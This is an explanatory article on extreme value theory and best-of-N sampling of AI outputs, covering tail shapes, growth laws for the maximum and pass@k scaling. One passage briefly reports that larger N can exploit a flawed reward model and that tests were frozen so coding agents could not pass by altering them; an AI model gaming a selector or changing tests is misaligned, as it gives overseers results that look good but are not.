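# Extreme value theory and the returns from sampling many AI outputs

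## What it means to take the best of many samples

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate how high a river will rise in the worst flood of a century, and insurers use it to estimate their largest losses. Leonard Tippett, one of its founders, worked for the British cotton industry and came to the subject by studying the strength of thread, which is only as strong as its weakest fibre. The same mathematics applies to the common practice of having an AI system produce many answers and keeping the best one.

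Language models are well suited to this because their output is random. A model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the software draws one response according to those probabilities, so sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different responses. In *best-of-N sampling*, a generator (the model, or a larger system built around it) produces N candidates, a selector scores each one, and the user gets the candidate with the highest score. Much of the appeal is that the generator needs no further training, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

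A long-jump final works in much the same way. Each finalist jumps up to six times, officials measure every valid jump, and only the longest counts. An erratic jumper can beat a steadier one who has a better average, because five bad jumps don't reduce the result of one good jump.

*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on kernels, the small programs that each carry out a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a specialised chip. The team gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model plain reference versions of 50 kernels and asked for faster ones, with 100 independent attempts per task. A test harness discarded every attempt that failed to compile or gave wrong numbers, timed the rest on the chip, and kept the fastest. A hundred attempts produced a correct program on only 10 of the 50 tasks, and the average speedup over the standard compiler was just 1.08.

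The team then replaced single responses with agents that each read their own error messages and timing data and revised their program over five rounds. Keeping the fastest result from five such agents gave a correct program on all 50 tasks and an average speedup of 1.62, compared with a median of 1.39 for one agent alone. Five samples from this better distribution outperformed a hundred single responses, although each sample took far more computation.

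### How the selector judges

*Quality* is what the user wants from an output, and the *score* is what the selector measures. In the kernel experiment the two nearly coincide, because the user wants a fast program and speed is a number the selector can measure almost exactly. Accurate timing still takes some care. *AdaExplore* (2026), another study of machine-written kernels, ran each program 10 times to warm up the chip and then timed 100 further runs. It also capped speedups at 10 to remove extreme outliers. The cap is sensible for computing an average, but it cuts off the part of the distribution that matters most for studying maxima.

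In other tasks, such as proving a theorem, an answer is either right or wrong. The best of N candidates is then right if any one of them is right, and the natural measure is *pass@k*, or *coverage*, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate with a single attempt. Making use of coverage requires a *verifier*, meaning anything that judges a candidate, to find the correct attempt. Some verifiers are exact or nearly so, such as a proof checker or a good set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the expected results). In coding and formal proofs, where such checks exist, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that gains in coverage turned directly into gains in performance. Without a check, coverage means only that a correct answer is among the attempts, not that it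 can be identified. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore treat coverage and the quality of the final choice as separate ingredients, both of which a system needs.

Most requests to a language model have answers that can't be checked with a clock or a proof checker, so the selector has to rely on a fallible score. Often the score comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to rate the quality of each output, typically using human preferences between pairs of responses. It can also come from a majority vote or another language model acting as judge. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) observes that a single reliable score per candidate is natural for code and arithmetic but much less so for questions about images, where a response may be partly right and partly wrong.

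A selector may also have to choose between correct and incorrect answers using only a fallible score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this case. The selector picks the answer that a reward model scores highest, so it succeeds only if the top-scoring correct answer outscores the top-scoring wrong one. More samples bring more correct answers and more wrong ones, so it is not obvious whether they make success more likely.

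### The distribution of the maximum

Suppose for now that the selector is perfect, so that the kept candidate really is the best of the N. Let F(x) be the probability that one sample has quality x or less. The *tail probability*, F̄(x) = 1 − F(x), is the chance that one sample exceeds x. The best of N samples is at or below x exactly when every one of them is. If the samples are independent and all come from the same distribution, each of those N events has probability F(x), and the probabilities multiply:

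Pr(max ≤ x) = Pr(X₁ ≤ x) · Pr(X₂ ≤ x) · … · Pr(X_N ≤ x) = F(x)^N = (1 − F̄(x))^N

This is exact for every N and every distribution. The maximum is the last of the sample's *order statistics*, which are its values sorted from smallest to largest.

The economist Charles Jones starts from the same formula in a model of technological progress. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), ideas are recipes, each with a productivity drawn at random, and the economy uses only the best recipe it has found. Jones relays an objection attributed to George Akerlof, that most combinations of ingredients are like chicken ice cream. They are, but a perfect selector discards the bad ones, so each wastes only the resources used to produce and test it.

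If only 1% of samples exceed a given quality level, the chance that 100 samples all fall short of it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the best of 100 exceeds it about 63% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 samples. The same formula applies to right-or-wrong tasks. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 3%, a hundred attempts would all fail only about one time in twenty, so Gemini's chance per attempt was probably below 3% on most of the 40 kernel tasks where its hundred attempts produced nothing correct.

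The formula also separates what depends on the task from what does not. A *quantile* is the value that a given fraction of samples fall below, so 99% of samples fall below the 99% quantile. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, replace each raw reward-model score with F(score), the chance that a fresh response to the same prompt would score lower. They call this a win rate. Win rates can be compared between prompts, whereas a raw score of 3.1 on one question and 2.4 on another cannot be ranked. As long as ties have zero probability, the win rates of single samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution, and the win rate of the best of N averages N/(N + 1).

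For N = 100, the expected quantile of the best sample is 0.990, whether the outputs are sonnets or sorting code. Best-of-N therefore has the same expected effect on rank in every task. Tasks differ in how much better a one-in-a-hundred output is than an ordinary one, and how much better again a one-in-a-million output would be.

### Light and heavy tails

Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates the difference by comparing men's heights with US city populations. The tallest adult man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people, and the ratio between the largest and smallest US city populations was at least 150,000. Meeting a few hundred men gives you a fair idea of how tall men get, but visiting a few hundred American towns picked at random may give you no idea that a city as large as New York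 is possible.

Height has a *light tail*, meaning that the tail probability falls at least as fast as an exponential. In an exponential distribution, raising a threshold by a fixed amount always excludes the same fraction of the samples above it. In a normal distribution, that fraction grows as the threshold rises. About 16% of samples lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, 2.3% more than two, and 0.13% more than three, so moving the threshold from one to two standard deviations excludes six-sevenths of the remaining samples, and moving it from two to three excludes sixteen-seventeenths. Distributions with a hard upper limit are also light-tailed, because no samples lie beyond the limit.

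City size has a *heavy tail*: the tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential. The standard case is the *power-law* or *Pareto* tail, in which F̄(x) is proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, doubling x always divides the number of samples ahead by four, wherever the walk has got to. A step from 10 to 11 therefore leaves 17% of them behind, but a step from 100 to 101 leaves only 2%. The *lognormal* distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal, is heavy-tailed as well, though its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. (Usage varies. Some writers keep "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, which would exclude the lognormal.)

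The type of tail a distribution has depends on how the quantity is measured. If x has a Pareto tail, then log x has an exponential one. Similarly, a program's running time cannot go below zero, but its speedup (the old time divided by the new time) has no obvious upper limit. The selector keeps the same program under either measure, but a chart of running times and a chart of speedups can give quite different impressions of how much the extra samples helped.

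Heavy tails also pull the mean of the maximum above its median, so the expected best of N can be a poor guide to what one run will produce. The median is the level that the best of N exceeds in half of all runs, and it is the solution of F(x)^N = 1/2. For 100 draws from a normal distribution, the median of the maximum is 2.46 standard deviations above the mean of a single draw, and the mean of the maximum is 2.51 above it. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2 that starts at 1, the median best of 100 is about 12 and the mean is about 17.7, because a few runs produce enormous values. An experimenter who averages the best of 100 over five runs will usually get less than 17.7. At α = 1, the median is about 145 and the mean is infinite.

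### Why the axis is logarithmic

Charts of best-of-N results nearly always put N on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. This is partly to fit a wide range of N legibly on one chart. Brown and colleagues varied the number of samples over four orders of magnitude, and on a linear axis reaching 10,000, everything up to 100 samples would fall in the first hundredth of the width.

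A better reason comes from how often new samples set records. Among N + 1 independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the next sample beats all N before it with probability 1/(N + 1). Jones gives the example of daily temperatures in Palo Alto. If days were independent draws, the chance that today is the hottest of K days would be 1/K. By the same symmetry, a second batch of N samples has an even chance of beating the best of the first. Going from 10 samples to 20 is therefore as likely to improve the best result as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The size of any improvement depends on the distribution's tail, and this determines the growth law for each kind of tail.

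A logarithmic axis can make results look better than they are, because each step to the right multiplies the computation required. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about charts of reasoning models, where benchmark scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model writes. The number of tokens must grow exponentially to sustain what looks like steady progress on these charts.

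Drawing more samples mainly takes more computation. Waiting time need not grow in proportion, because independent samples can run in parallel. But as Jacobson and colleagues note, a batch is finished only when its longest response is, so the delay is itself the maximum of N draws and grows slowly with N.

### What the formula assumes

The formula F(x)^N assumes that samples are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, but real systems violate both assumptions. They also lack the perfect selector needed to predict the quality of the kept output from the formula.

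Fresh samples from one model with one prompt meet the independence assumption, given that model and that prompt. But if the model favours a wrong approach to the problem, the same mistake can appear in all hundred responses. It is therefore an error to estimate F from many tasks or many models and then apply F(x)^N to a hundred samples from one model on one task, because those samples resemble one another far more than a hundred draws from the wider pool would. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for larger N to improve final answers: diversity among the candidates and a reliable selector.

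The distribution stays the same only if the generator ignores its earlier results. The refining agents in the kernel experiment start each round of revision from the previous round's timings, so the fifth program comes from a different, and hopefully better, distribution than the first.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a larger N can make results worse when the reward model used as the selector has flaws, since a longer search is more likely to find an output that exploits them. A verifier's error rates also don't carry over from one generator to another, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises measuring them again whenever the generator changes, at least where safety depends on the verdict. Even in the kernel experiment, which relied on a clock and tests, Wang and colleagues had to freeze the test suite before their agents wrote any code, so that no agent could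 pass by altering the tests. In their results, "correct" means close to the reference output on the test inputs, within a tolerance of 1% for most tasks and up to 10% for a few.

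## How fast the maximum grows under each kind of tail

The best of N samples sits, on average, at the quantile N/(N + 1), so roughly one new sample in N would beat it. Jones makes this precise with a theorem about N·F̄(max), the expected number of samples in a fresh batch of N that would beat the current best. All the growth laws follow from this theorem.

### Jones's theorem

Suppose the distribution is continuous and its tail probability F̄ strictly decreases. Take a number m between 0 and N, and let x be the level at which F̄(x) = m/N. Since F̄ decreases, N·F̄(max) is at least m exactly when the maximum is at or below x, which happens with probability (1 − F̄(x))^N. Therefore

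Pr(N·F̄(max) ≥ m) = (1 − m/N)^N → e^(−m) as N grows.

The limit e^(−m) is the tail probability of a standard exponential variable ε, which has mean 1. Therefore F̄(max) is approximately ε/N, whatever the distribution. The approximation is already good at N = 100, where the left-hand side for m = 1 is 0.366 and the limit is 0.368.

Jones found related results going back to 1959, but notes that the standard treatments do not emphasise the link between the number of draws, the shape of the tail and the growth of the maximum. The theorem makes few assumptions and covers distributions with or without an upper limit, but it does not cover scores with ties, such as ratings from 1 to 10.

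In nine runs out of ten, ε lies between about 0.05 and 3, so the best of 100 usually falls between the level that 3% of samples exceed and the level that 0.05% exceed. That range is 1.9 to 3.3 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution, and 6 to 44 for a Pareto distribution with α = 2 that starts at 1.

The theorem also gives the number of samples needed to reach a target. With N = 1/F̄(x) samples, the chance that at least one exceeds x is about 63%. For a normal distribution, N is about 740 when x is three standard deviations above the mean, 32,000 at four and 3.5 million at five. Each further standard deviation multiplies N by a larger factor than the one before.

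### From the tail to the growth law

To find how the maximum grows, set F̄(max) = ε/N and solve for the maximum. The exponential distribution with mean 1 is the easiest case. Its tail probability is e^(−x), so

max ≈ ln N − ln ε.

The term −ln ε varies from run to run, but its distribution does not depend on N, and its mean is 0.577 (Euler's constant). Doubling N therefore adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the expected maximum, whatever the value of N. A second batch of N samples raises the maximum only half the time, so the average increase when it does is about 1.39.

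A change of variable extends this result to other distributions. Applying an increasing function to every sample leaves their order alone, so the best sample stays the best. In a *stretched exponential* distribution, F̄(x) = exp(−x^β), and x^β has an exponential distribution. The maximum of x^β therefore grows as ln N, and the maximum of x grows as (ln N)^(1/β). The tail is heavy when β is below 1. With β = 1/2, for example, the maximum grows as the square of ln N. (Jones and many others call this the Weibull distribution, which invites confusion with the Weibull limit described below.)

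The normal distribution behaves much like the case β = 2. Far from the mean, its tail probability is close to e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). Setting this equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives

x²/2 + ln x + ½ ln(2π) = ln N.

For very large N the first term dominates the left-hand side, so x ≈ √(2 ln N). This is the usual statement of the law for normal samples, and it is a poor approximation at the values of N that people actually use. At N = 10 it gives 2.15, while the true expected maximum is 1.54. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen ways of computing this number, treats √(2 ln N) as an upper bound and calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". Keeping the smaller terms gives a better formula for the typical maximum, which appears in Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*:

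b_N = √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)).

At N = 100, the correction lowers the estimate from 3.03 to 2.37. The mean of the maximum is 2.51, a little above this typical level. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum of N samples is μ + σe_N, where e_N is the expected maximum for a standard normal distribution.

If ln X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then X is lognormal, and its maximum over N samples grows as exp(σ√(2 ln N)). Jones writes this as exp(√ln N), leaving out the factor σ√2. The omission matters because the factor is inside the exponent rather than multiplying the whole expression. With σ = 1 and a million samples, the full formula gives 192 and Jones's gives 41.

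A Pareto distribution that starts at 1 has F̄(x) = x^(−α), so

max ≈ (N/ε)^(1/α).

For a power-law tail with index α, the maximum of N samples grows as N^(1/α), rather than as a power of log N. Doubling N multiplies the maximum by 2^(1/α), however large it already is.

When the distribution has a ceiling x₀, we can track the gap between the maximum and x₀. Many bounded distributions satisfy F̄(x) ≈ b(x₀ − x)^c near the ceiling, for some positive b and c, which gives a gap of (ε/(bN))^(1/c). A uniform distribution has c = 1, so doubling N halves the gap. When c is larger, fewer samples fall near the ceiling, so the gap shrinks more slowly. *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (Hansen, 2020) gives an example with c = 3, where shrinking the gap tenfold takes a thousand times as many samples.

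The maximum approaches some ceilings even more slowly, so a hard limit on quality does not guarantee that sampling will get close to it. If F̄(x) = exp(−1/(x₀ − x)) near the ceiling x₀, the gap between the maximum and the ceiling shrinks only as 1/ln N and is still about 0.07 after a million samples.

### Expected maxima

The table gives the expected maximum of N samples for six distributions. The stretched exponential has β = 1/2, the lognormal has σ = 1, and the Pareto has α = 2 and starts at 1. The last column shows how doubling N changes the expected maximum.

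| Distribution | Growth law | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 10⁴ | N = 10⁶ | One doubling of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | gap falls as 1/N | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | halves the gap to 1 |
| Standard normal | √(2 ln N) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 4.86 | adds 0.24 at N = 100, 0.14 at N = 10⁶ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | ln N | 2.93 | 5.19 | 9.79 | 14.39 | adds 0.69 |
| Stretched exponential | (ln N)² | 10.1 | 28.5 | 97.4 | 209 | adds 7.6 at N = 100, 20 at N = 10⁶ |
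| Lognormal | exp(√(2 ln N)) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 134 | multiplies by 1.25 at N = 100, 1.14 at N = 10⁶ |
| Pareto | √N | 5.7 | 17.7 | 177 | 1,772 | multiplies by 1.41 |

Several rows have exact formulas. The expected maximum of N exponential draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, and the Pareto row is close to 1.77√N. The normal row has no exact formula for general N and requires numerical integration. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple approximation, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, for N from 2 to 10⁸. It is within about 0.01 of all four normal entries.

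Going from 100 samples to a million takes ten thousand times as much computation. For the normal distribution, that roughly doubles the expected maximum, from 2.51 to 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. For the Pareto distribution, it multiplies the maximum by 100. If output quality is normally distributed, nearly all of the worthwhile benefit may come from the first few dozen samples. With a Pareto tail, each doubling of the number of samples raises the maximum by the same 41%, so whether to continue depends on whether that gain justifies doubling the computation.

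The tail also affects how much the maximum varies between runs. A second formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues gives the standard deviation of a normal maximum as 0.43 at N = 100 and 0.25 at N = 10⁶, so the best of a very large batch is quite predictable. The standard deviation of the exponential maximum is about 1.28 at both sizes, and that of the Pareto maximum with α = 2 is infinite.

### The three limits

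Classical extreme value theory starts from a different question: after shifting and rescaling, what shape can the distribution of the maximum approach? The *Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem* answers it. Suppose that for some constants a_N > 0 and b_N, the distribution of

(max − b_N) / a_N

converges as N grows, and that the limit is not concentrated on a single point. Then, up to a further shift and rescaling, the limit must be one of three:

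- the *Fréchet* distribution, with Pr(U ≤ u) = exp(−u^(−α)) for u > 0;
- the *Gumbel* distribution, with Pr(U ≤ u) = exp(−e^(−u)) for every u;
- the *Weibull* distribution, with Pr(U ≤ u) = exp(−(−u)^c) for u < 0.

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the three forms in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko showed in 1943 which distributions lead to each. The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to be normal.

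All three limits are Jones's variable ε in different units. For a Pareto tail, max/N^(1/α) approaches ε^(−1/α), which has a Fréchet distribution. For an exponential tail, max − ln N approaches −ln ε, which has a Gumbel distribution. Below a ceiling, the gap multiplied by N^(1/c) approaches a constant times ε^(1/c), and the negative of ε^(1/c) has a Weibull distribution. A single expression covers all of them:

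U = (ε^(−ξ) − 1) / ξ,

where ξ is the *tail index*, and where −ln ε takes over at ξ = 0. The index is 1/α for a power-law tail and −1/c for a ceiling of the type above. It is zero for everything with a Gumbel limit.

Hansen explains why the Weibull form is so common in the study of material strength. A chain breaks at its weakest link, and no link can have a strength below zero. The minimum strength therefore approaches a floor, just as a maximum can approach a ceiling.

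A tail has a Fréchet limit if and only if F̄(tx)/F̄(t) approaches x^(−α) as t grows, so it does not have to be an exact power law. Far enough out, multiplying the threshold by x divides the number of samples above it by about x^α. Student's t distribution meets this condition, with α equal to its number of degrees of freedom.

The theorem applies only if a limiting distribution exists, and for some variables none does. Jones gives the example of a variable whose logarithm has a Pareto tail, so that F̄(x) = 1/(ln x)^α. Its typical maximum grows as exp(N^(1/α)), and no shifting or rescaling produces a limiting distribution. Taking the logarithm of the maximum first does produce one, but the theorem allows only shifting and rescaling. Jones's own theorem still applies, since F̄(max) behaves the same way for every continuous distribution.

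### Heavy-tailed does not mean Fréchet

*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) points out that the lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed but has the Gumbel limit and a tail index of zero. The same is true of the stretched exponential with β below 1.

The maximum of N lognormal samples has a Gumbel limit because its variation shrinks relative to its size as N grows. With σ = 1, the ratio of the maximum's 95th percentile to its 5th falls from 4.0 at N = 100 to 2.2 at N = 10⁶, and it continues to fall towards 1. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the ratio is about 7.6 at both values of N. Once the lognormal maximum varies by only a few percent, its distribution has nearly the same shape as that of its logarithm. The logarithm is the maximum of N normal samples, which has a Gumbel limit.

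Some AI papers treat the two classifications as one. Yano and colleagues, for example, match light-tailed distributions with the Gumbel limit and heavy-tailed ones with the Fréchet limit when they introduce the theorem. The match is correct for the Pareto distribution, their example of a heavy tail. Their results about correct and incorrect answers depend on the limits and the constants a_N and b_N, so the loose labels don't affect those results. But a reader who takes the labels literally would assign the heavy-tailed lognormal a power-law growth rate it doesn't have.

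The reverse inference also fails, because distributions with a tail index of zero can have maxima that grow at very different rates. Jones, who applies the laws to work out how quickly an economy must test ideas to keep growing, uses the Gompertz distribution, a standard model of human lifespans, to show how wide the Gumbel class is. In one version, its tail probability is exp(−(e^x − 1)) and its maximum grows as ln ln N. Going from 100 samples to a million raises the expected maximum from about 1.8 to 2.7. The lognormal distribution in the table also has ξ = 0, but the same increase in N raises its expected maximum from 13.6 to 134.

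### Changing the unit changes the tail

Taking logarithms, y = log x, turns a Pareto tail, x^(−α), into an exponential one, e^(−αy). Squaring a Pareto variable is a milder change, but it still halves α and so doubles the tail index.

Suppose the quality of a model's outputs, measured in points, is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and each extra point doubles what a customer would pay. The price then has a Pareto tail with α = 1.44. Doubling the number of samples adds 0.69 points to the expected quality of the best one and multiplies its typical price by 1.62. Returns to sampling diminish steeply when measured in points but follow a power law when measured in revenue. Quality can therefore be light-tailed while its economic value is heavy-tailed. Testing whether each point doubles the price requires data on what customers would pay, as well as data on points.

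Pachebat applies the same fact to image and data generators, many of which work by feeding normal random noise through a neural network. In the usual designs, the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Such networks turn light-tailed noise into light-tailed outputs, so they can't reproduce the heavy tails of data such as insurance claims or financial returns. Pachebat takes logarithms of the data before training and undoes the logarithm after generation. The network still produces light-tailed numbers, but exponentiating them makes the tail heavy. In 2,880 benchmark runs, this was the only method that never diverged severely.

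The choice of units can also add or remove a ceiling. A percentage score stops at 100 even when the ability it measures has no upper limit. Suppose the fraction of programs that finish within time t is proportional to t^c for small t. The best time then falls towards zero as N^(−1/c), and the best speedup, which is inversely proportional to time, grows without limit as N^(1/c). On a real chip, programs need some minimum time to run, so the speedup also has a ceiling and eventually stops following the power law.

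The right unit depends on the quantity being forecast. A growth law describes only the quantity whose tail it is based on, so a forecast of revenue requires the tail of the revenue distribution.

### Over a finite range, tails look alike

In the table, the expected maximum of 10 samples is 5.6 for the lognormal and 5.7 for the Pareto. At N = 100, the values are 13.6 and 17.7. An experimenter with a few noisy runs at each of these sizes could easily fail to tell the two distributions apart, although their expected maxima differ by a factor of 13 at N = 10⁶.

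The lognormal can pass for a power law even at large N. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law N^(1/α) is a straight line of slope 1/α. The slope for a lognormal is

σ / √(2 ln N),

which falls as N grows, but extremely slowly. With σ = 1 it is about 0.19 at a million samples and 0.18 at ten million. Over that range the curve is almost indistinguishable from the line of a Pareto distribution with α a little above 5. With σ = 2.6, the slope at a million samples would be about 0.5, the same as for the Pareto row of the table.

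A normal distribution can be mistaken for an exponential one in a similar way. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a straight line in ln N to the expected normal maximum for N from 2 to 300 and gets 0.659 + 0.396 ln N. The line accounts for 98.9% of the variance, which most experimenters would take to confirm logarithmic growth. Extended to a million samples, the line predicts a maximum of 6.1 standard deviations, but the true value is 4.86. About one in 1.7 million samples from a normal distribution exceeds 4.86, while only one in roughly two billion exceeds 6.1.

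### Normal maxima converge slowly

The theorems describe a limit, and for normal samples the distribution of the rescaled maximum approaches that limit very slowly. Lei and colleagues recount Hall's 1979 proof that the largest error in the Gumbel approximation shrinks no faster than 1/ln N, however one chooses a_N and b_N. Halving 1/ln N requires squaring the number of samples.

In the Gumbel limit, the maximum falls below the level b_N defined earlier with probability 0.368. The exact probability is 0.406 at N = 100 and 0.391 at N = 10⁶, so taking ten thousand times as many samples removes only about two-fifths of the error. The exponential distribution has the same limit but converges far faster, with an error of order 1/N.

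How much this matters depends on the use. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses the approximation to relate the number of samples to how strongly best-of-N favours high-reward answers. It simulated the maxima of normal samples 10,000 times for each N and found a close fit to the Gumbel curve from N = 32 upwards. Hansen ran ten million simulations each at N = 100 and N = 1,000 and found visible discrepancies at both, though they were smaller at 1,000. The examples with a Pareto tail and with a ceiling showed none in the same test. The two accounts are compatible, since how noticeable an error of a few hundredths is depends on the chart.

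The Gumbel approximation is much worse for unusually good results. Zapata (2025), in *Sharp large deviation estimates for Gaussian extrema*, points out that the probability of a very high normal maximum falls much faster than the Gumbel limit predicts, and derives more accurate estimates. The exact probability that the best of 100 normal samples is more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 35,000. The Gumbel approximation with the constants above gives about 1 in 3,000, nearly twelve times the exact value. Anyone who knows the distribution F of a single sample can avoid this error by computing F(x)^N directly.

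## Repeated attempts at problems with a yes-or-no answer

When an answer is either right or wrong, all correct answers tie, so Jones's theorem does not apply. The tail that matters is instead the tail of difficulty across problems, meaning how many problems a model solves only once in a thousand attempts, or once in a million.

### A single problem

Since k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds,

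pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Each further attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts fail by 1 − p, so the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. For small p, this is close to e^(−pk), and halving it takes about 0.69/p more attempts, however many have already been made. At p = 1%, the chance of failure is about 50% after 69 attempts, 25% after 138 and 0.1% after 690.

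In practice nobody knows p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and a few attempts reveal little about it. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven independent attempts by a language model at a problem in arithmetic algebraic geometry, one of which gave the correct answer. The natural estimate of p is 9%, and at that rate 50 attempts would almost certainly include a success. But one success in eleven is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any p from about 0.2% to 41%, and at 0.2% there is about a 90% chance that all 50 attempts would fail.

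To measure pass@k on a benchmark, researchers usually draw n samples per problem, with n larger than k, and count the correct ones, c. They then compute the fraction of all possible sets of k samples that include at least one correct one,

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and average this over the problems. The estimate is unbiased and makes use of every sample. It has no value for k above n, so a forecast for more attempts than anyone has made needs a model of how p varies.

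### Large Language Monkeys

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage systematically on 128 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, 128 harder competition problems from MATH, 130 formal theorems whose proofs software could check, competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix real faults in software projects. They drew 10,000 samples per problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where they stopped at 250 because each attempt is a long exchange with software tools.

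Coverage rose with more attempts on all five tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The very small Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests over 10,000 attempts. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. These models are weak by today's standards, but the experiment is still one of the largest with public data, and much of the later theory is based on it.

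There were exceptions. All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen little code in training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every GSM8K problem except one, which had an incorrect answer key.

Coverage on GSM8K and MATH also counts lucky guesses, because grading uses only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found it valid in over 90% of cases. They did not do this for Pythia-160M. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so guessing may account for part of Pythia-160M's 57% coverage on MATH.

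### The puzzle

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a MATH problem correctly 27% of the time on average. If p were 27% on every problem, coverage would reach 99.8% after 20 attempts. Brown and colleagues measured 82.9% after 100 attempts and 98.4% after 10,000. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average p, coverage is highest when all problems are equally hard, so variation in difficulty can only lower it.

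Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves, though not all, roughly followed

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the task. When coverage is close to 100%, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved. Doubling k therefore divides the unsolved share by a fixed factor, 2^b. On a single problem, doubling k squares the chance of failure, which is a far faster decline once that chance is small. Somehow an average of exponentials falls only as a power law.

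### Where the power law comes from

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolve the puzzle by looking at how p varies across problems. Let f(p) be the density of p over the benchmark. The expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

After k attempts, nearly all problems with a per-attempt success probability p well above 1/k have been solved, and nearly all those with p well below 1/k remain unsolved. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. For large k, this depends only on the shape of f, the density of p across problems, near zero. If f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) there, the share is about (C/b)·k^(−b), which is a power law in k.

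Their first theorem makes this exact. Suppose that near p = 0 the density equals C·p^(b−1), for some positive b and C, plus an error that is smaller by some positive power of p. Then for large k

−log(pass@k) ~ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The second theorem is the converse. If −log(pass@k) ~ A·k^(−b), then under mild regularity conditions

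f(p) ~ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) as p approaches 0.

The unsolved share can therefore follow a power law in the number of attempts only if the density of p follows a power law near zero, and each exponent determines the other. When b = 1, the density is flat near zero. For example, if p is uniform between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). When b is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so there are many very hard problems.

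A benchmark made of layers of increasing difficulty can illustrate b = 0.3. Half the problems have p = 10%, a quarter have p = 1%, an eighth have p = 0.1%, and so on, with each layer having half as many problems and one-tenth the p of the one before. Making ten times as many attempts solves roughly one more layer, which halves the unsolved share. That share is about 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. In general, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is 10.1 times as many for b = 0.3. Getting from 8% to 1% would take three more halvings, for a total of about ten million attempts per problem.

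A problem with success chance p takes 1/p attempts on average to solve. This number exceeds t exactly when p is below 1/t, which happens with probability proportional to t^(−b). The expected number of attempts therefore has a Pareto (power-law) tail with α = b. For b = 0.3, the tail is so heavy that the expected number of attempts, averaged over problems, is infinite.

With an exact verifier, you need fewer attempts than these figures suggest, because you can stop working on a problem at the first success. In the layered benchmark, with a limit of 10,000 attempts per problem, the average used is only about 1,200, and raising the limit tenfold multiplies that average by about five.

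A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so the power law can't continue forever. If every problem has some chance of success, the curve becomes exponential once the number of attempts k passes 1/p, where p is the hardest problem's chance of success per attempt. But with 128 problems in the layered proportions, the hardest would have a p of about one in ten million, so 10,000 attempts would be far too few to reach the exponential part.

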